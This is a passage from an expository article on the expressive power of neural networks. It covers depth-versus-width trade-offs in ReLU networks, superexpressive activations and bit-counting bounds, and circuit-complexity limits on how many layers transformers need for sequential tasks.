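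The number of digits depends on how rounding errors grow. According to a general bound in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), if layer $j$ adds an error of at most $\delta_j$ and layer $t$ has Lipschitz constant $K_t$, the final error is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \delta_j \prod_{t=j+1}^{L} K_t.$$

A layer of 100 units with weights up to 1 can multiply errors by as much as 100, so each additional layer can require about seven more binary digits of accuracy. Vardi and colleagues therefore let $c$ grow in proportion to $L$. The narrow network then has about $n^2L^2$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about $n^2L$ for the original. They expect, but don't prove, that the extra factor of $L$ can shrink or disappear when errors grow slowly, which seems to be common in practice.

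Every wide ReLU network has a narrow substitute whose size is polynomial in the size of the original. But Eldan and Shamir's function shows that replacing some depth-3 networks with depth-2 networks requires exponential width. Depth is therefore more powerful than width in the worst case, though many deep networks may have shallow substitutes of reasonable size.

The theorem also requires that the inputs come from a bounded region and that their distribution not concentrate too much probability in a very small volume. The narrow network is then accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta > 0$ we choose. It can fail when an input lies so close to a jump in one of its digits that the two test points end up on different pieces of the sawtooth. Making $\delta$ smaller requires larger weights but no extra units. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that a narrow network that matches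 the original exactly on every input would in general need more parameters than the original.

### Long numbers and sequential time

The narrow network can be far larger than the one it replaces. The network from the beginning has 10 inputs, width 100, depth 10 and 82,001 parameters. If its inputs and weights lie between $-1$ and 1 and the allowed error is 0.01, the formulas in the proof use about 828 binary digits per value, so a packed layer is a single number with about 83,000 binary digits. The narrow network has to extract about 68 million digits one after another, and each extraction takes up to four layers, so it can need as many as 270 million layers and 30 billion parameters. The proof's error bound would allow about a third as many digits, but the network would still be enormous. The theorem describes how the number of parameters grows, and in this example the constants and logarithms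 matter more than the extra factor of $L$.

The network also needs weights of up to about $2^{nc}$ to turn the tiny difference between the two test points into a 1. In this example, that number has roughly 25,000 decimal digits. The theorem states a smaller bound, with $2^{6Ln}$ as its main factor, but this seems to be a mistake in simplifying the exponent.

Vardi and colleagues also give a version in which no weight exceeds 2. It divides all the signals by a large constant and restores the scale at the end by doubling repeatedly, which raises the number of parameters to about $n^3L^3$. The network still needs precision, because the signals have to keep all their digits. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, enough to hold six of the four-digit values in the example.

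The narrow network therefore replaces much of the width with precision. A layer of $n$ values with $c$ digits each contains $nc$ digits, and the narrow network has to store all of them in one number. The polynomial ODEs that simulate Turing machines likewise store a whole tape in one variable. If every number in a network has a small, fixed number of digits, a narrow network can't store a wide layer this way, and the proof no longer applies.

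Replacing width with depth also gives up parallel computation. A computer with enough processors can evaluate all the units in a layer at once, so the original network needs only about $L$ steps, one per layer. The narrow network needs about $n^2L^2$ steps, because it reads one digit at a time and must finish each unit before starting the next. Intermediate designs also exist. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) uses networks that memorize labeled data points by extracting digits in groups, and changing the group size trades width against depth.

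## Moving the complexity into activations and weights

A narrow ReLU network can imitate a wide one by packing many values into one number, but it needs more layers as the required accuracy increases. With some other activation functions, a single architecture of fixed width and depth can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy, with only the weights changing. Yarotsky (2021) calls these activations superexpressive in *Elementary superexpressive activations*.

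### An activation that lists functions

With a suitable activation, a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable on $[0,1]$. Polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate every such function, and there are only countably many of them, so they can be listed as $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ Petersen and Zech describe an activation $\sigma$ whose graph follows $p_i$ between $2i$ and $2i+1$, with straight lines filling the gaps. The unit $\sigma(x + 2i)$ then equals $p_i(x)$ on $[0,1]$. To approximate a function, one finds a polynomial $p_i$ close to it and sets the bias to $2i$.

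A theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 extends this to several variables. Some functions of two variables are simple combinations of functions of one variable. For positive numbers, for example, $xy = e^{\ln x + \ln y}$. Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, in the version that Yarotsky uses, shows that every continuous function on $[0,1]^d$ is a sum of $2d+1$ terms of this kind:

$$f(x) = g(z_1) + g(z_2) + \dots + g(z_{2d+1}), \qquad z_i = \lambda_1\chi_i(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_d\chi_i(x_d).$$

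The constants $\lambda_j$ and the inner functions $\chi_i$ are the same for every $f$. Only $g$ depends on $f$, and it may be much more complicated than $f$. If one unit approximates each one-variable function, the network has two hidden layers, with $2d^2+d$ and $2d+1$ units. With ten inputs, it has 231 units regardless of the accuracy required.

Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus were the first to prove a result like this, in 1999. Their activation is analytic, strictly increasing and sigmoidal. For $d$ inputs, their network has $6d+3$ units in the second hidden layer, each with its own $3d$ units in the first. With two inputs that comes to 105 units, compared with 15 in the construction above. An increasing function that stays between 0 and 1 can rise only slightly on most parts of the list, so the output weights have to magnify tiny differences. Namig Guliyev and Vugar Ismailov later constructed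 smooth sigmoidal activations whose values an algorithm can compute. With one of these activations, a network needs only one hidden unit for functions of one variable, as Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) recount in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*.

Functions with a similar property also occur naturally. The Riemann zeta function $\zeta$, which number theorists use to study the primes, takes complex numbers as inputs. In 1975 Sergei Voronin proved a universality theorem for it, which *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compares to a chameleon. Take any function $f$ that is continuous on a disc of radius $r < 1/4$ around 0, complex-differentiable inside it, and never zero there. For every tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a real number $t_0$ such that

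$$\left|\,f(s) - \zeta\!\left(s + \tfrac34 + it_0\right)\right| < \epsilon$$

throughout the disc. Every polynomial meets these conditions after we add a large enough constant. With a scaled input, a complex bias and a constant to subtract at the end, the real part of $\zeta$ could therefore serve as a one-unit universal activation.

According to *An effective universality theorem for the Riemann zeta-function* (2016), Fekete constructed an even older example in 1914, a power series whose partial sums come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on $[-1,1]$ that is zero at 0. The only thing to choose is the number of terms, which specifies the target in the same way as the bias $2i$ or Voronin's $t_0$.

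### Sine, arcsine and a very precise weight

Maiorov and Pinkus built their list into the activation. Yarotsky showed that much simpler activations are enough. One of his constructions uses the sine and the floor function $\lfloor t\rfloor$, which rounds down to a whole number. The floor function divides the inputs into $N$ small cells numbered $1, \dots, N$. In cell $n$, the network outputs the fractional part of $s\sin(wn)$, scaled to the range of the target. The whole function then depends on two weights, $s$ and $w$.

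Suppose there are three cells and the target values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. With $w = 1$ and $s = 24$, we get

$$24\sin 1 \approx 20.195, \qquad 24\sin 2 \approx 21.823, \qquad 24\sin 3 \approx 3.387.$$

The fractional parts are 0.195, 0.823 and 0.387, all within 0.025 of the targets.

This works for any targets because $\sin 1$, $\sin 2$ and $\sin 3$ are rationally independent, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero. As $s$ increases, the three fractional parts trace a path that eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point in the unit cube. Yarotsky proved that for any number of cells, some $w$ makes the sines rationally independent. Voronin's theorem relies on a similar fact. *A survey on the theory of universality for zeta and L-functions* (2014) explains that the logarithms of the primes are rationally independent, so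 shifting $\zeta$ can match any allowed target.

These targets happen to allow a value as small as $s = 24$. In the long run, only one value of $s$ in 8,000 puts all three fractional parts within 0.025 of given targets. With 100 cells, the proportion is about one in $10^{130}$, so $s$ will typically have about 130 digits. Yarotsky notes that finding such a number is practically infeasible even for fairly few cells.

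The floor function jumps, but Yarotsky proved that two continuous activations, sine and arcsine, are also enough. Together they replace a lot of depth. The sawtooth $T^{20}$, which took 20 hidden layers of ReLU units, needs only one unit of each kind:

$$T^{20}(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\!\Big(\sin\!\big(\pi(2^{20}x - \tfrac12)\big)\Big).$$

Adding $x$ to a sawtooth of this kind gives a continuous staircase, with flat steps joined by ramps of the same length. The staircase can replace the floor function on its flat parts. To handle the ramps, Yarotsky splits a one-variable target function into four pieces, each zero wherever its own staircase rises. The superposition theorem then extends the construction to functions of more variables.

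One activation can do both jobs. In 2022 Shijun Zhang, Zuowei Shen and Haizhao Yang introduced the elementary universal activation function (EUAF), which Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) write in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* as

$$\text{EUAF}(x) = \begin{cases} x/(1-x) & \text{for } x \le 0, \\ \big|\,x - 2\lfloor (x+1)/2\rfloor\,\big| & \text{for } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

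The right half of EUAF is a triangle wave, and the left half can supply rationally independent numbers. An EUAF network with 11 hidden layers and width $36d(2d+1)$ can approximate every continuous function on a $d$-dimensional cube. The width is 108 for one input and 7,560 for ten. Li and colleagues prove that an EUAF network of fixed size can also approximate the target's first derivatives if the target is smooth enough, but their bound on the width is $4^d(5d^2+8d+3)$, or about 611 million for ten inputs.

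### Why common activations fall short

Most activations in practical use are not superexpressive. If they were, a network with a fixed architecture could approximate sine waves with any number of oscillations, so its output could change sign arbitrarily often. A ReLU network can't do this because the bound on its number of linear pieces also limits its sign changes.

For smooth activations, Yarotsky uses a theorem by Askold Khovanskii about Pfaffian functions. These are built from a chain of functions in which each one's derivative is a polynomial in $x$, the function itself and earlier members of the chain. The sigmoid is an example because $y' = y(1-y)$. Khovanskii proved that the length of the chain and the degrees of the polynomials limit how many zeros a Pfaffian function can have, unless it is zero everywhere. Sums and compositions of Pfaffian functions are also Pfaffian, with limited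 complexity, so a network with a fixed architecture can change sign only a limited number of times, whatever its weights. The result covers tanh, the Gaussian and softplus, as well as activations made of several Pfaffian pieces, such as the ReLU and the threshold function.

The sine has infinitely many zeros, so it isn't Pfaffian on the whole line. It is Pfaffian on any bounded interval, but its complexity grows with the interval's length, and a large weight stretches a short interval of inputs into a long one. Yarotsky left open whether the sine alone is superexpressive.

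### Three cells and one integer

These proofs show that suitable weights exist but give little information about their size. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give a formula for a bound on that size in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*. Their network stores the target in a single integer $K$ and recovers the value for each cell as the remainder after dividing $K$ by that cell's own divisor.

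We can use the same three cells and target values as before. If the allowed values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the targets are levels 1, 4 and 2. For $N$ cells and $J$ levels, the divisors are

$$p_i = 1 + i\,(J+1)\,N!, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

With $N = 3$ and $J = 5$, they are 37, 73 and 109. No two of them share a factor greater than 1, and the formula guarantees this in general. The Chinese remainder theorem then says that some integer below their product, 294,409, has any three remainders we choose. Here that integer is $K = 110{,}964$:

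| Cell | Inputs | Divisor | $\lfloor K/p\rfloor$ | Remainder | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0$ to $1/3$ | 37 | 2,999 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | $1/3$ to $2/3$ | 73 | 1,520 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | $2/3$ to $1$ | 109 | 1,018 | 2 | 0.4 |

For $x = 0.5$, the first layer computes $\lfloor 3x\rfloor = 1$, which corresponds to cell 2. The second layer computes the divisor, 73, and its reciprocal. The third multiplies the reciprocal by $K$ and rounds down to get 1,520. The fourth uses four units to multiply 73 by 1,520, and the output layer subtracts the product from $K$ and multiplies the remainder by 0.2. With $D$ inputs, the network has width $\max(D,4)$ and depth 5, regardless of the target accuracy. As written, the network fails when an input coordinate is exactly 1, because the floor function then gives a cell outside the grid. An extra row of cells would fix this.

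The cost is in $K$. Each divisor is one more than a multiple of $N!$, so it has roughly $N\log_2 N$ binary digits, and $K$ can be almost as large as the product of all $N$ divisors. For a target with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the number of cells grows like $\epsilon^{-D}$, so $K$ has at most on the order of

$$\epsilon^{-2D}\log(1/\epsilon)$$

bits. Fan and colleagues obtain smaller exponents for smoother targets and acknowledge that the integer can be enormous.

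### How many bits a function takes

Some of this complexity is unavoidable. A fixed arrangement of units whose weights contain $n$ bits in total can compute at most $2^n$ different functions, so the counting argument for universal differential equations also applies here. To approximate every function with slope 1 or $-1$ on each of 99 equal subintervals of $[0,1]$ to within 0.01, the weights need at least 99 bits. For functions of $d$ inputs with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the same argument gives a minimum on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ bits, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

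Cheng and colleagues come much closer to this minimum. Their simplest version stores the level of each cell as one digit of an integer. In the example, the levels 1, 4 and 2 become $1 + 4\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 25 = 71$, which has 7 bits, while $K$ has 17. A more compact version stores the differences between neighboring cells. Neighboring values are close enough that each difference is $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 or 2 levels, so one base-5 digit per cell suffices at any accuracy.

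For functions of one variable with slope at most 1, values between $-1$ and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the formulas give these sizes for the main stored integer:

| Method | Cells | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remainders (Fan and colleagues) | 200 | up to 252,000 |
| One digit per cell (Cheng and colleagues) | 201 | up to 2,010 |
| Differences between neighbors (Cheng and colleagues) | 201 | about 470 |
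| Minimum from the argument above | | 99 |

The last method has the best possible growth rate, $\epsilon^{-d}$, and uses the fewest possible hidden units. Cheng and colleagues prove that for $d \ge 2$ inputs, a network can be universal with $d+1$ hidden units but not with fewer. Their network has $d$ units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

A network whose first layer has fewer than $d$ units is too narrow at any depth, as with ReLU networks. A single hidden layer of fixed width $n$ also fails, however large $n$ is. Each unit is constant along some direction, so taking derivatives along $n$ suitable directions in turn reduces the network to zero. The function $e^{\|x\|^2}$ does not vanish under any such sequence of derivatives, which leads to a fixed lower bound on the error in approximating it.

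The activation in this minimal network is a huge lookup table that lists the answers for every grid and every stored integer. With a simpler activation, equal to $2^t - 1$ for negative $t$ and $\lfloor t\rfloor$ otherwise, the network needs only $d+3$ units but stores one full digit per cell. Cheng and colleagues checked their two minimal networks in exact arithmetic on functions of two and three variables. The stored integers had up to about ten million bits, too many for standard 32-bit numbers to hold.

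In principle, a weight can hold the information in its size or in its digits after the binary point. Continuous activations limit this choice. As Cheng and colleagues explain, *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) proves that if a fixed-size network's activation has a bounded Lipschitz constant, its largest weight must grow exponentially in $\epsilon^{-d}$. With such an activation, a small change in the weights changes the output only slightly, so digits far after the binary point contribute almost nothing.

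Fixing the number of units therefore doesn't prevent the rapid growth with dimension that affects wide networks. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the minimum number of bits by 1,024, though the network still has only 11 hidden units.

### A ReLU network that receives its target as input

The information about the target function $f$ doesn't have to be in the weights either. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, construct a ReLU network of width at most 12 whose weights never change. For an $f$ with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the network takes $d+2$ inputs: the point $x$, a number that encodes a description of $f$, and the tolerance $\epsilon$. After the network's output is fed back into it $T$ times, its first $d$ outputs are within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$.

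This doesn't contradict Yarotsky's result, because $T$ depends on the target and the tolerance. The network, when unrolled into separate layers, gets deeper as the task gets harder. For piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients, $T$ grows only polynomially with the time a computer needs to evaluate the function. The encoding needs infinitely many digits to specify an arbitrary continuous function at every accuracy. The digits of the input describe the target, as the starting values do in the universal polynomial ODE, and depth provides the steps needed to process them.

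### Counting bits in deep ReLU networks

ReLU networks can also store a lot of information in a few weights if they are deep enough to extract it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much they can store. It is the largest $N$ for which the network can label some set of $N$ points with zeros and ones in all $2^N$ possible ways by changing its weights. The sign of $\sin(wx)$ has infinite VC dimension, although it has only one weight, $w$.

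Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers is at most on the order of $WL\log W$, and that some networks nearly reach this limit. The VC dimension is therefore roughly proportional to $W$ when the number of layers is fixed. If depth grows in proportion to $W$, it can reach about $W^2$, so about $\sqrt N$ parameters might be enough to memorize $N$ labeled points.

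Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed that this is possible, up to logarithmic factors, for points that are not too close together. The network sorts a million points into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and packs each group's labels into one number. For a given input, it selects its group's number and reads it one bit at a time by bit extraction, using a few parameters per bit. It needs on the order of 1,000 parameters, but some of them have about 1,000 bits. Storing a million arbitrary binary labels takes a million bits, so any design with 1,000 parameters needs at least 1,000 bits per parameter on average.

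The same effect explains the fastest known approximation rates for ReLU networks. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) proved that a constant-width network with $W$ parameters, and depth proportional to $W$, can approximate functions of $d$ variables with a bounded Lipschitz constant to within about $W^{-2/d}$. Networks of constant depth achieve only about $W^{-1/d}$. With two inputs, halving the error takes twice as many parameters in the very deep network and four times as many in the constant-depth network.

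The VC dimension shows why the faster rate is the limit. A function can have a small bump of height $2\epsilon$, pointing up or down, at each of about $\epsilon^{-d}$ grid points. Any network that approximates this function to within $\epsilon$ must have the right sign at every grid point. A network that can do this for every choice of signs has a VC dimension of at least about $\epsilon^{-d}$, so $W^2$ must be at least that large too.

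The faster rate also requires weights that depend discontinuously on the target. Suppose instead that the $W$ weights changed continuously with the target. Consider sums of $W+1$ separate bumps, each about $W^{-1/d}$ wide and high, with coefficients between $-1$ and 1, at least one of which is 1 or $-1$. The possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a $(W+1)$-dimensional cube. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some pair of opposite points on this surface must have the same $W$ weights. The network's output is then the same for the two corresponding functions, $f$ and $-f$, so its error on one of them is at least the height of a bump. Weights that depend continuously on the target therefore can't achieve an error below about $W^{-1/d}$ for every target.

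*Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) had already shown that for functions of one variable, dropping the continuity requirement reduces the error by at least a logarithmic factor. But these are worst-case results, and *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) points out that continuous weight selection might still achieve the faster rates for most functions of practical interest.

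The example with remainders has the same kind of discontinuity. If the middle value falls from 0.8 to 0.6, $K$ jumps from 110,964 to 127,096. When a target value is close to the boundary between two levels, an arbitrarily small change can cause such a jump.

Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits in each one makes the different designs comparable. The following figures are for functions of four variables with a bounded Lipschitz constant, at a tolerance of 0.01. They use the growth rates that Cheng and colleagues give and leave out constant factors, except for the exact parameter count in the last row:

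| Network | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, shallow | $10^8$ | about 7 | $7 \times 10^8$ |
| ReLU, very deep | $10^4$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| Fixed size, storing differences | 15 | $10^8$, nearly all in one parameter | $10^8$ |

The parameter counts differ by a factor of several million, but the totals differ by a factor of only seven. Comparing architectures by parameter count is therefore fair only when the precision of the parameters is stated. If every parameter has 32 bits, memorizing a million arbitrary labels takes at least 31,250 parameters, whatever the depth or activation.

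Depth keeps some advantages even when we count bits, because counting bits limits only what a network can do for a whole class of targets. A particular function may have a much shorter description. The deep ReLU network for $T^{20}$ needs only a few simple weights, such as 2, $-4$ and $-\tfrac12$, which take a few bits each. A network with one hidden layer needs more than a million units to compute the same function, however precise its weights are.

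## Depth as sequential computation in transformers

The networks discussed so far had a fixed number of inputs. A large language model has to process texts of any length with the same layers, so a longer text gives it more to compute without adding sequential steps. It may therefore be unable to do a task in which too many steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

### The same number of layers for every text

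These models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. The length of that list is the model's width. Each layer updates the lists in two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Position $i$ computes a query $q_i$ from its list, and every position $j$ computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Position $i$ then receives the weighted average

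$$a_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}.$$

If one key matches the query much better than the others, attention returns almost exactly the value at that key's position, so it can look up an entry elsewhere in the text. In the second stage, a small feedforward network processes each position separately.

A computer can work on all positions in a layer at the same time, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next. A model with 80 layers therefore takes 80 sequential steps to produce a token, whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. The longer text requires a million times as many query-key comparisons, but those within each layer can all happen in parallel.

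Most large language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other.

### $\mathrm{TC}^0$, $\mathrm{NC}^1$ and the unproved assumptions

The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Such circuits can multiply and divide numbers and add up long lists of them.

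A fixed-depth transformer can't solve any problem outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) state this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* for models whose weights are easy to compute and whose numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits, about as many as it takes to index a position. The limit holds because a fixed-depth threshold circuit can compute each layer, including the sums over all positions. Stacking these circuits, one per layer, gives a circuit whose depth still doesn't depend on $n$.

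Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that if the number of bits of precision stays fixed as $n$ grows, the transformer can solve only problems in $\mathrm{AC}^0$. This class allows only AND, OR and NOT gates, so unlike $\mathrm{TC}^0$ it doesn't include parity. They also confirmed the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit for logarithmic precision with fixed-point numbers rounded after every addition, but left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

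Both limits are exact if the model also gets a polynomial number of blank tokens as working space. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that fixed-depth transformers can then solve every problem in $\mathrm{AC}^0$ with fixed precision and every problem in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ with logarithmic precision. This assumes that each position can store at least about $\log n$ bits, and width beyond that doesn't let the transformers solve any more problems.

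To conclude that a transformer can't solve a particular problem, we also need to know that the problem lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. The usual candidate is deciding whether five objects all end up where they started after a sequence of $n$ rearrangements. This problem is in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and depth proportional to $\log n$. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$ reduces to this one, so it lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if and only if the two classes differ. Everything in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, but nobody has proved that $\mathrm{NC}^1$ is larger.

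Other impossibility claims rest on related assumptions:

| Claim about transformers with logarithmic precision | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed depth can't track five objects through arbitrary rearrangements | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{NC}^1$ |
| Fixed depth can't decide whether a path connects two points of a network | $\mathrm{TC}^0$ doesn't contain all problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
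| Fixed depth can't evaluate an arbitrary logic circuit | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{P}$ |
| Narrow models need on the order of $\log n$ layers to decide connectivity | The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture |

The first assumption implies the second, which *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls a common conjecture, and the second implies the third. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that many computers with limited memory, exchanging messages in rounds, need on the order of $\log n$ rounds to tell one ring of $n$ points from two rings of $n/2$ points.

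All four assumptions still appear to be open as of December 2026. Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are far too weak to settle the first three. In August 2026, Nag proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* that two layers of threshold gates need nearly $n^3$ connections to solve a certain problem from a class much larger than $\mathrm{P}$. But circuits in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ may have any fixed number of layers and any polynomial number of connections.

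### Following pointers one at a time, or by doubling

Consider a list in which each entry gives the position of the next entry to read. The first row below the positions is the list itself:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step ahead | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 steps ahead | 9 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
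| 4 steps ahead | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 steps ahead | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose each entry in a list is a pointer to another position in the list. Starting from position 1, following eight pointers might lead through positions 4, 9, 2, 7, 10, 5 and 3 to position 6. A transformer can follow one pointer per layer by using the number it has just read as the query, the positions as keys and the entries as values, so following $k$ pointers this way takes $k$ layers.

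Doubling takes far fewer rounds. In the first round, every position looks up the entry its pointer leads to and stores the result. Position 1 points to 4 and position 4 points to 9, so position 1 now stores 9, which is two steps ahead. In the second round, every position does the same with its new pointer, and the jumps become four steps long. After the third round, position 1 stores 6, which is eight steps ahead. When $k$ isn't a power of two, we can combine jumps of different lengths, such as 8, 4 and 1 for $k = 13$.

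This uses 30 lookups instead of eight, because all ten positions take part in every round. A transformer computes every position in every layer anyway, so the extra lookups don't require more layers.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of this task for decoders. Each hop goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In *baebcabebdea*, the final *a* leads to the *b* after the previous *a*, and that *b* leads to *c*. Sanford and colleagues proved that

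$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers are enough for $k$ hops, with one attention head per layer (a single copy of the calculation above), constant width and numbers of about $\log n$ bits. For 1,000 hops that is 11 layers. They also proved that the depth must grow in proportion to $\log k$ when the width is much smaller than $k$, but only by assuming the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture.

The trained models showed the same pattern. On texts of 100 letters, four layers were enough for up to four hops, five layers for eight, and six layers for 16.

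Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, so they perform many more sequential steps than a transformer, but those steps follow the order of the text rather than the order of the hops. Sanford and colleagues proved, without assuming any conjecture, that such a network needs either at least $k$ layers or a width on the order of $n/k^6$.

### Regular languages and connectivity in logarithmic depth

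Merrill and Sabharwal applied the same idea of combining steps in parallel to regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking five objects is one example, and it takes 120 states.

Each symbol in a string acts as a function from the machine's current state to its next state, so a transformer can process the string in fewer than $n$ sequential steps, where $n$ is the number of symbols. It can compose the functions for neighboring symbols, then compose the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 symbols. In this construction, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough. A version that repeats the same eight layers needs about twice as many in total, but its weights don't depend on $n$.

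We can also use these formulas to find how long an input a given depth can handle. With 32 layers, the first formula covers strings of up to 64 symbols, and with 80 layers, up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 in their introduction, apparently because they left out the rounding.

Deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph is like following pointers, except that each node can have several pointers. Suppose the model has computed which pairs of nodes are connected by a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps. Then there is a path of at most $2^{\ell+1}$ steps from $i$ to $j$ if, for some node $k$, one of these shorter paths goes from $i$ to $k$ and another from $k$ to $j$. Each doubling of the path length takes two layers, and the full construction takes $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers for $n$ nodes.

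By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs a blank token for every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Input length therefore becomes a problem long before depth does.

To see how much depth models need in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects through a series of even permutations (those made from an even number of swaps). The longest series a model could track with 95 percent accuracy doubled with about every 4.8 additional layers. At six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations. Their fitted curves give a limit of about 30 permutations for six layers of width 1,024, and about 310 for 24 layers of width 512.

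### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

A single layer can fail at even two successive lookups. If the text contains tables for two functions $f$ and $g$, computing $f(g(x))$ requires finding $g(x)$ before looking it up in the table for $f$. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* proved in 2024 that one layer can't do this if $H(d+1)p < n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of entries in each table, $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ is the dimension and $p$ is the precision in bits. The proof treats attention as communication with a limited number of bits. The last position has to send its query before $g(x)$ is available, so the reply would have to contain nearly the whole table for $f$.

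For more than one layer, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional lower bound. In their task, each lookup depends on the previous result and on an extra argument:

$$i_1 = f_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = f_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell).$$

The input lists the function tables first, starting with the last function, and ends with the arguments $w_\ell$. In a decoder, the positions that hold the tables can't attend to the arguments, so they can't combine lookups in advance by doubling, and the final positions have to do the lookups in order. An encoder doesn't have this restriction, so it can perform $L$ lookups with on the order of $\log L$ layers.

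For every fixed $L$, a decoder with $L+1$ layers can solve the task with $L$ functions using a width that grows only like a power of $\log n$. A decoder with $L$ layers can't solve it if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

The exponent is so small that, with two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06 and the theorem rules out almost nothing. For the right-hand side to reach 1,000, the text would need $10^{768}$ tokens. The theorem shows that one layer can make an exponential difference for very long inputs, but it can't be used to estimate how many layers a real model needs.

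Chen and colleagues point out that a similar bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, a barrier much like the one for ReLU networks. Their proof avoids this barrier by relying on the decoder's inability to look ahead. Their bound doesn't cover plain pointer following. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) described an unconditional bound for that task as apparently still open.

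Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved unconditionally that adding a layer to a transformer of any depth lets it recognize more languages. Their transformers round all numbers to a fixed precision, except inside attention, and the same weights must work for inputs of every length. The task is to recognize strings made of a given number of alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s, such as *aaabbaaaa* for three blocks. A model with $k$ layers can do this for $k+2$ blocks but not for $k+3$.

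These transformers are equivalent to programs that count symbols and compare the counts, and each layer allows one more level of nested counting. The proof restricts the strings until the outcome of every comparison at the innermost level is fixed, so that level can be removed. Repeating this leaves a program with a single level, which can't detect the order of the symbols. The proof of Safran's hierarchy for ReLU networks removes layers in a similar way.

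The example depends on the lack of position information. A model with access to the previous symbol could count the switches between *a* and *b*. Yang and colleagues therefore extended the hierarchy to models with several common ways of encoding positions.

In experiments, trained models without position encodings lost accuracy at close to the number of blocks the theory predicts. Models with one, two and three layers were 100 percent accurate on three, four and five blocks respectively. With one more block, their accuracy fell to 22, 51 and 37 percent.

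### Using width instead of depth

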